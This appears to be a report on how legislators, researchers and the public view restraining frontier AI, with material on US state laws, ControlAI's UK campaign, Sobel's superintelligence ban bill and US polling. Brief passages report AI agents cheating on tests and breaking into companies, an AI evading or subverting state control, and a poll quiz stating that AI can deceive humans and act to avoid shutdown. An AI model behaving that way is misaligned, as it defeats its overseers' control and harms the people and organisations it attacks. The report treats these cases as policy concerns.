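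The defeat of a bill to slow AI would be good evidence of legislators' views on a slowdown only if the bill was simple. A legislature might reject a bill combining a six-month pause, a new government department and long prison sentences. Members who wanted the pause but not the prison sentences would have voted with those who wanted neither. A separate vote on an amendment containing only the pause would show much more clearly how many members supported it.

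### The state sponsors' letter

On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of the three state laws called on all frontier AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and independent third parties would be able to verify it. None of the three laws requires such a framework. The sponsors were Bores, Gounardes, Wiener and two Illinois legislators, Rep. Daniel Didech and Sen. Mary Edly-Allen.

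In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly, the sponsors wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted companies to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems, which is kind 4 (slowing jointly with rivals). The word "slow" appears in the headline but not in the statement itself.

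| | The three state laws | The sponsors' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Agree with rivals to pace development |
| Effect on training new models | None, if the company meets its duties | Slower until safety catches up |
| Outside checks | Annual audits of compliance, in Illinois only | Third parties verify the pacing agreement |
| Legal force | Binding | None |
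| Kind of restraint | 1 | 4 |

As a rough guess, the laws might sit at 2 and the letter at 6 on the scale from 0 to 10. A spatial model could not have revealed that difference from the sponsors' votes, because with existing law at 1, their yes votes showed only that their preferred positions lay above the midpoint of 1.5.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the sponsors wanted more all along but wrote bills that could pass. Wiener has reason to think this way, since Newsom vetoed his stronger bill and signed his weaker one. Another is that the sponsors may have changed their minds. The statement cites recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, and all three laws came before the break-ins became public. In 2024 Wiener promoted SB 1047 by saying that innovation and safety "can go hand in hand", which is much milder than warning of a catastrophe that only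 pacing is likely to prevent.

The third possibility is that they do not think a state can slow frontier AI. A state can regulate companies that do business there, but it can't negotiate with China or exempt rivals from federal antitrust law. The sponsors gave a related reason, that AI was likely to advance faster than governments were acting. They added that they did not see the framework as a replacement for state, federal or international action.

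It isn't safe to assume that many of their colleagues agree. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have 510 seats in total, so the five signatories are about 1% of the members. Lead sponsors are also likely to care more about AI safety than the legislators who vote for their bills. The letter was easy to sign, since it required nothing of anyone and left the decision to the companies. A bill in any of the three states that required developers to join a verified pacing agreement, once their main rivals had joined too, would force the other legislators there to take a position on kind 4.

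## Parliamentarians outside the United States who back binding limits

The best evidence about legislators in other countries is a statement from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence. The group has been asking British parliamentarians to sign it since late 2024. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). The total was 125 by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by two members of a community that works with ControlAI. In August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the total as "125+". Unless the group had stopped updating the figure, few parliamentarians signed in response to the break-ins that summer.

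The first of the statement's three short paragraphs says that scientists and AI company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The second praises specialised AI but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a promise Labour made before the 2024 election.

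ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names 120 people, not counting one duplicate.

| Chamber | Named signatories | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | about 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12% |
| Welsh Parliament | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 8% |

The Lords has no fixed size, so its share is approximate. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments in May 2026, so some of these signatories may no longer hold seats. The Welsh parliament also grew to 96 seats at that election. lgonza puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure seems to come from dividing all 125 by the membership of the Commons and Lords, although 32 of the 125 sit in neither house. The other 93 make up between 6% and 7% of the two houses.

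The 44 MPs who signed include 25 of the 411 Labour MPs elected in 2024 (6%), five of the nine from the Scottish National Party (SNP), three of the 121 Conservatives, all four Plaid Cymru MPs and all four Greens. The Liberal Democrats, the Alliance Party and the SDLP have one each. MPs in small parties do not expect to run the country, so they risk less by promising to regulate. Conservatives are the largest party group among the signatories in the Lords, where members never face an election and have less to fear from party managers.

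### Whether "binding regulation" means a ban

A rule is binding if the law enforces it, whatever the rule requires. A signatory could therefore want a ban, a licence to build superintelligence with a regulator's approval, or only a duty to publish safety tests. A signature is reliable evidence only of support for legally enforced rules of kind 1 (disclosure and safety testing). The European Parliament has already voted for rules that strong in the AI Act.

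Believing that superintelligence *would* compromise national security, not merely that it could, is a good reason to want a ban, but signatories have described quite different aims. Viscount Camrose, AI minister in Rishi Sunak's government, wants off-switches and independent oversight, TechRepublic reported. That is closer to kind 2 (a conditional pause). Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Fortune that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". She also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*).

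ControlAI opens the web page that reports the 125 supporters by saying that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent the risk of extinction. A reader could easily conclude that all 125 want a prohibition, which would overstate what they signed.

### Alex Sobel's bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post argue briefly for a new law.

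The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft published by ControlAI, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The American Sanders–Casar bill defines it mainly by comparison with human cognitive performance. It would ban a system that outperformed people at most intellectual work but posed no such threat, while the British bill would allow it.

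The draft bill would also regulate the steps that might lead to superintelligence:

- Large suppliers of AI computing power would record who uses it and for what, and inspectors could enter premises and test AI systems. This is kind 3 (building the tools to slow later).
- Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in four abilities: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.
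- Intentionally letting AI do AI research largely by itself would be a crime, with a sentence of up to life in prison. Research would remain legal if a person approved its aims and methods before each main stage.
- Ministers could order a developer to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months at a time, which is kind 2.

The rule about the four abilities may be the most restrictive. General-purpose models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so a strict minister could use the rule to stop most frontier training in Britain. The bill is therefore kind 6 (a superintelligence ban) and could easily become kind 5 (pausing without waiting for rivals), since it would apply whatever other countries did. It would cover work done in Britain, including at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but not work done wholly abroad. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide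 ban.

Sobel's argument for the bill disputes the first premise of the case for racing, that the country with the best AI gains a decisive advantage. Writing for PoliticsHome, he said that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. It would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. If he is right, no country would gain by building one first. But weaker systems that people can still control do give their owners an advantage, so countries would still have reason to race up to the limit.

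Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories make up about 5% of Parliament. Stan reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is much better evidence of support for kind 6 than the statement, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill that would ban superintelligence. At least one of them, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, is not among the 120 people named under the statement, so the overlap between the two groups is unclear.

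The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills like Sobel's very rarely become law because they lack government support and get little parliamentary time. The second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described an upcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru signatory as the first of its kind, which suggests MPs had not properly debated Sobel's bill.

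### How ControlAI recruits signatories

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff approached politicians one by one, explained the risk of extinction and asked for a signature. According to lgonza, they had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Others signed without a meeting. ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives. British subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, but these directly produced only an estimated five to ten signatures.

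ControlAI publishes the names of people who sign but not of those who refuse, so the conversion rate is the only indication of how many were unpersuaded. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate does not mean that half of all parliamentarians would sign. The five chambers have roughly 1,700 members, about nine in ten of whom had not had a meeting. The share of MPs who would agree with the text if asked could therefore be well above the 6.8% who signed.

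lgonza rates the statement as a "high" commitment, a category that the assessment illustrates with publicly backing specific legislation. That seems too generous, because the statement names no bill. A Labour MP who signed it was asking a Labour government to keep its own promise. Sponsoring Sobel's bill or voting for it against the government's wishes would have cost much more. Serving ministers, like other serving officials, could hardly contradict government policy by signing.

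### Debates, amendments and committee reports

Parliament has often discussed these questions without voting on them. In December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot call a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament 2025). When the Lords took a question on superintelligence in January 2026, a speaker reminded the House that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of AI that might "evade human oversight and control" (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). Three days later Lord Hunt, a signatory, led a full debate. One speaker recalled that a committee led by Mary Warnock had proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament 2026). Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd spoke of AI's "transformative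 potential" for Britain (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

Some peers who want an AI law have other priorities. Lord Holmes, who is not a named signatory, opened a Lords debate in June by calling for a broad AI bill to help "citizens, creatives, consumers, innovators and investors" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). An earlier private bill on regulating AI had its first reading, a formality without debate, in March 2025 and went no further (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

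In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency (kind 2). Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May.

Committee reports are useful evidence because ControlAI did not recruit the committees' members. Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and four of the 12 members listed in its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had signed the statement. The committee approved the report for printing the day after Sobel introduced his ban. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee called for a new oversight body with power over the entire AI supply chain. Depending on its powers, such a body could fit kind 1 or kind 2.

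Chris Bloore is the only named signatory among the 11 members of the Commons business committee. In October the committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), covers gaps in Britain's rules, including independent checks on safety claims, controls on training and a "power to stop". Interest in kinds 1 and 2 therefore extends well beyond the people ControlAI has persuaded.

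### Canada and Germany

ControlAI also claims more than 30 supporters among Canadian lawmakers. If all of them sit in the federal parliament, they hold about 7% of its 448 seats, close to the British share. One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed.

The Canadians may have endorsed a stronger measure than the British, because lgonza describes the Canadian campaign as one to prohibit superintelligence. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to enforce such a prohibition. It says that Canada should negotiate this regime, so ControlAI probably adapted it from the Canadian text. Supporting the statement counts as kind 6, pursued jointly with other countries. The German page lists one supporter from the 630-member parliament, Matthias David Mieves.

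ControlAI reports briefing lawmakers only in Britain and the United States. Its totals therefore do not measure opinion in the European Parliament, France, Australia or Japan, where the campaign may not have approached lawmakers.

### Whether signatures move a government

The best precedent for signatures leading to a law is the Big Ask, a British campaign for climate legislation that the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. But the Big Ask had the support of nearly ten times as many MPs as ControlAI has. It also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations behind it and campaigned on an issue that most politicians already accepted. Even large numbers may not be enough,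 since Zero Hour, a later climate campaign, won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers over more than five years without getting its bill passed.

The British government changed its position on AI in the autumn of 2026. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). In October ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese (2026)). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must keep control of AI and that self-improving systems could be a dangerous tipping point.

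In the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham attributed the change to advice from the AI Security Institute, talks with AI companies and conversations with other leaders. The institute had written to him the day before that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. He also said that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined. ControlAI's campaign may have made the change easier, since it had briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor, but recent events and official advice seem to have mattered more.

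Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Openness and independent checks are kind 1, and human control could become kind 2 if governments gained the power to intervene. He asked companies to be transparent but announced no law requiring it, so the government had still not delivered the binding regulation that all the signatories wanted. Camrose's off-switches and independent oversight would fit easily within Burnham's principles. The 70 or so signatories of the September letter want a ban, which his government has rejected.

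## Whether elites or the public are closer to a pause

Only about 5% of British MPs and peers have asked their government to ban superintelligence, while several polls have found that about two thirds of American adults would support some kind of pause. These figures come from different countries and measure different things, so they are weak evidence that the public is far more willing to stop AI than the people in charge. The British figure counts only politicians who signed a petition, while the polls count anyone who said yes when asked. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same question, which no published survey seems to have done for any of the six kinds of restraint.

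### Where experts and the public answered the same questions

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came closest to a direct comparison of experts and the public. It surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including some on policy and ethics (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). It weighted the adults' answers to match the population but not the experts' answers, because there are no reliable figures on who works in AI. The expert results therefore describe only the people who replied.

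O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey of researchers included some questions from 2023 polls of the British public. The researchers worked in 92 countries, but those in Britain did not differ much from the rest on the main issues.

The first six rows below compare Pew's two groups. Most of the figures are in a second chapter of Pew's report, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) gives the public's exact figure on regulation. The last two rows compare O'Donovan's researchers with British adults.

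| View | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | 36 |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Very or extremely concerned about lost jobs | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | 4 |
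| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | 58% | 2 |
| The risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | 19 |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% | Over 35 |

Experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but the two groups were almost equally worried that governments would regulate it too weakly. Optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone wants it restrained. But Pew did not say what the regulation would cover, so some respondents may have been thinking of privacy and others of extinction.

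A gap between researchers and the public can depend largely on how many people in each group have no opinion, as a question about copyright shows. Among O'Donovan's respondents, 47% of researchers and 37% of the British public said that companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on their work. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among those with an opinion, about 49% of each group said companies should need permission.

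O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", but they had no result from the public to compare with the answers. Their study therefore has no comparison on the pace of AI, where one would be most useful.

### What Americans say about speed

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. The share of adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and each pollster worded the question differently.

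The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% called the pace "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

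When Pew asked a similar question in February, before the summer's break-ins, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). The two results are so close that the break-ins may have changed few people's minds about speed. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, compared with hardly any of AP-NORC's. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75%, higher than September's.

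In May, 71% of respondents told YouGov and The Economist that AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Around the start of the year, six in ten voters told Fox News that the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, Bevan reported. Those voters could have been thinking of uses such as chatbots in schools, without having any view on frontier training.

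Most of these answers don't refer to a specific policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* came a little closer to doing so in September, when it found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

### Polls that asked about a pause

In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on developing AI that could "outperform humans at most tasks". The pause would last until stronger regulations were in place. Sixty-seven percent favoured a pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure (Verasight, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025).

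The question attributed the idea to experts and included no argument against it, which probably raised support. It also didn't specify whether other countries would pause too, so supporters could have meant kind 4 (slowing jointly with rivals) or kind 5 (pausing without waiting for rivals). Others may have wanted something closer to kind 6 (a superintelligence ban), since the pause covered only AI that could beat people at most tasks.

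That autumn the Future of Life Institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults by the research firm Bryson Gillette. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Separately, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once people had confirmed that they could control it. This figure is easy to confuse with support for the pause.

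Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal in September 2026. The news site Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in favour. The proposal combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the poll doesn't measure support for either part alone. Common Dreams did not print the question, and a description that mentioned China or prison sentences might have produced different results.

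### How a middle option changes the result

The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, tested how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two approaches at a time. One approach was to make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proved them safe. This ban is much stricter than a ban on superintelligence and is closest to kind 5.

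Another approach, called regulatory guardrails, would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results, with the share choosing the first-named approach before the dash:

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
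|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, so at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Support for banning data centres locally fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to meet safety rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) interprets support for the AI ban as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated, which fits these numbers well.

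More than 21% might support a pause if it were the only bill before Congress, since some voters who prefer guardrails might still back it. The result suggests that the order of bills matters. If Congress passed a testing law first, voters would compare a pause with that law instead of with no regulation, and public support for the pause might fall, just as a modest law can reduce the votes for a later pause in a legislature.

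Agreement is highest on questions that offer no alternative. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. A person can hold both views and still prefer guardrails to a halt today, since companies could improve current models considerably before reaching either limit. But people also tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements when agreeing requires no sacrifice.

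In Bryson Gillette's poll, 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. But heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

### What is known about each kind of restraint

The table below compares the public's answers with the best evidence about the other groups. "Unknown" means that no survey, vote or signature count usefully measures a group's support, although individual members may have taken a position.

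| Kind of restraint | Researchers | Security officials | Legislators | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure and safety testing | Unknown | 93% of 42 American practitioners wanted a regulatory standard for AI's cybersecurity risks (2026) | Illinois Senate, 52–5 (2026); European Parliament, 523–46 (2024) | 65% preferred required government review to voluntary review (2026) |
| 2. Conditional pause | 93% of 51 experts (2023) | Unknown | California Assembly, 48–16 (2024) | 86% wanted an off switch (2026) |
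| 3. Building the tools to slow later | About 4% of staff at three companies signed a request (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. Slowing jointly with rivals | 34.7% preferred slower progress for all projects (2023) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5. Pausing without waiting for rivals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 63% chose a ban over no regulation, 21% over guardrails (2026) |
| 6. Superintelligence ban | 7% of 111 said never to build AGI (2025) | Unknown | About 5% of British MPs and peers asked for a ban (2026) | 82% opposed building smarter-than-human AI before companies can show control (2026) |

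Half of the table's 24 cells are unknown, including five of the six for security officials. No two of these groups were asked the same question in any row. Researchers and the public are both close to a consensus on a conditional pause, but the researchers were asked about dangerous capabilities and the public about an off switch.

The 75-point gap on superintelligence in the bottom row is partly due to differences in the questions. Field asked who would never want AGI, while the AI Policy Institute asked about waiting until companies could control smarter-than-human AI. A closer match for Field's 7% is the 30% of adults in Bryson Gillette's poll who thought superhuman AI should never be developed. That comparison reduces the gap to 23 points, though the definitions still differ.

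#### Why 34.7% and 64% do not compare

In AI Impacts' survey, 34.7% of researchers preferred slower progress, while 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The difference of about 29 points does not measure how far apart the two groups are.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers from around the world in October 2023, while AP-NORC surveyed only American adults in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies. The researchers imagined every project changing speed together, while the adults judged the speed of AI in their own country. Wording alone can change results substantially. The five polls that Hendrix collected differ by as much as 22 points, although all of them covered American adults in the same year.

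Researchers may also have moved closer to the public since 2023. If the respondents to the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 were typical of researchers, more than half of researchers now favour slowing or stopping, and the gap between them and the public is less than 14 points.

The two groups differ more clearly in how many want AI to go faster. In 2023, 38.4% of researchers preferred faster progress, and in 2024, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Only 8% of adults in the AP-NORC poll and 2% in Pew's thought AI was moving too slowly. The questions differ here too, but the results, together with Pew's comparison of experts and the public, make it likely that the public is more cautious about speed. They do not show that the public is closer to supporting a particular kind of pause.

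### Why the public may be more cautious

#### Knowledge

In Bryson Gillette's poll, people who knew more about what current AI can do were more cautious than those who knew less. Among those with high scores on a quiz, 71% thought that expert-level AI should never be developed or should wait until it was safe, compared with 45% of those with low scores.

The quiz may have measured worry as well as knowledge. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes this has a reason to be careful. Self-described experts were more open to unrestricted development, as were people with low scores. AI researchers also know far more than a typical high scorer, so the pattern may not extend to them.

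#### Financial stake

Seventy-six percent of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of adults. Many experts also expected other people to lose work, with 62% predicting fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he imagines "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway he uses.

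McClain and colleagues report that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI.

Money can't explain all of the experts' optimism. Most of O'Donovan's respondents worked outside industry, and 54% of the whole sample thought AI had more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Academics can gain grants and reputation from AI, but they usually gain much less than employees with shares in an AI company.

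#### Distance from the technology

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people who work closely with a technology are less certain about it than people one step away. This could explain why some researchers are more doubtful than executives or investors. It does not explain the views of the public, who are further away still but much less enthusiastic. More than a third of British adults thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but almost no researchers did.

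Using AI every day may make people less supportive of restrictions, since they see its benefits first-hand. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, among the highest shares of any group. But people who already like AI may also use it more.

#### Who the experts are

Part of the gap between experts and the public comes from the higher share of men among the experts. Among Pew's experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI. The overall figure was 47%, which implies that about 74% of the experts were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 42%, and the gap with the public would have been about 31 points instead of 36.

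Age may also explain part of the difference in concern between researchers and the public. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. A group of researchers with few people over 65 would probably be less worried than the public even if expertise had no effect on concern.

#### Responsibility for the consequences

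People in power have reasons for caution about a pause that poll respondents lack, because they would have to run it. A president who ordered a pause would take the blame if China gained the lead or share prices collapsed. Leaders would also take some of the blame for an AI disaster, but a disaster may seem less likely or further away.

Officials and the public also seem to have different priorities. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important aim for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Bessent, by contrast, sees a Chinese lead as the biggest risk. This might reflect his responsibilities or the views he held before he took office.

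In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55% of voters supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them, even after being told that the standards might slow American progress while China continued without restrictions. But shared standards are much milder than a pause, and nobody seems to have tested support for a pause with the same warning.

### Whether politicians misjudge their voters

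Even a politician who wants to follow public opinion may misjudge it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron analysed surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 American state politicians estimated their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact politicians, which Broockman and Skovron thought might be one cause.

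Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later found the same bias among most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. If this bias extended to AI, politicians would probably underestimate support for restricting companies, usually the more left-wing position. But AI does not divide voters in the usual way, since most Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported a bill from two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

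*The People Think What I Think* (2024), by Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira, found that unelected elites, including lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, also misjudged public opinion, mainly by assuming that the public agreed with them. This challenges the idea that elites always err in the same direction. By this pattern, an official who opposes a pause would underestimate public support for one, and a campaigner for one would overestimate it.

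The people who write to politicians about AI may also lead them to err in the opposite direction from the one Broockman and Skovron found. An MP who judged public opinion by emails from ControlAI's subscribers might overestimate support for a ban.

All such studies need a correct figure to compare with politicians' guesses, and there is no obvious one for a pause. A legislator who guessed that 30% of voters wanted to ban more powerful AI would be 33 points too low by one of the AI Policy Institute's questions and nine points too high by another. The guess might also be a sensible forecast of support after a long campaign, when voters had heard both sides' arguments.

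Better polling might not change many legislators' minds. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions (*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, 2021). Only 11% looked, and they were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. Legislators have even less reason to study polls about a pause while most voters give AI a low priority when they choose a candidate.
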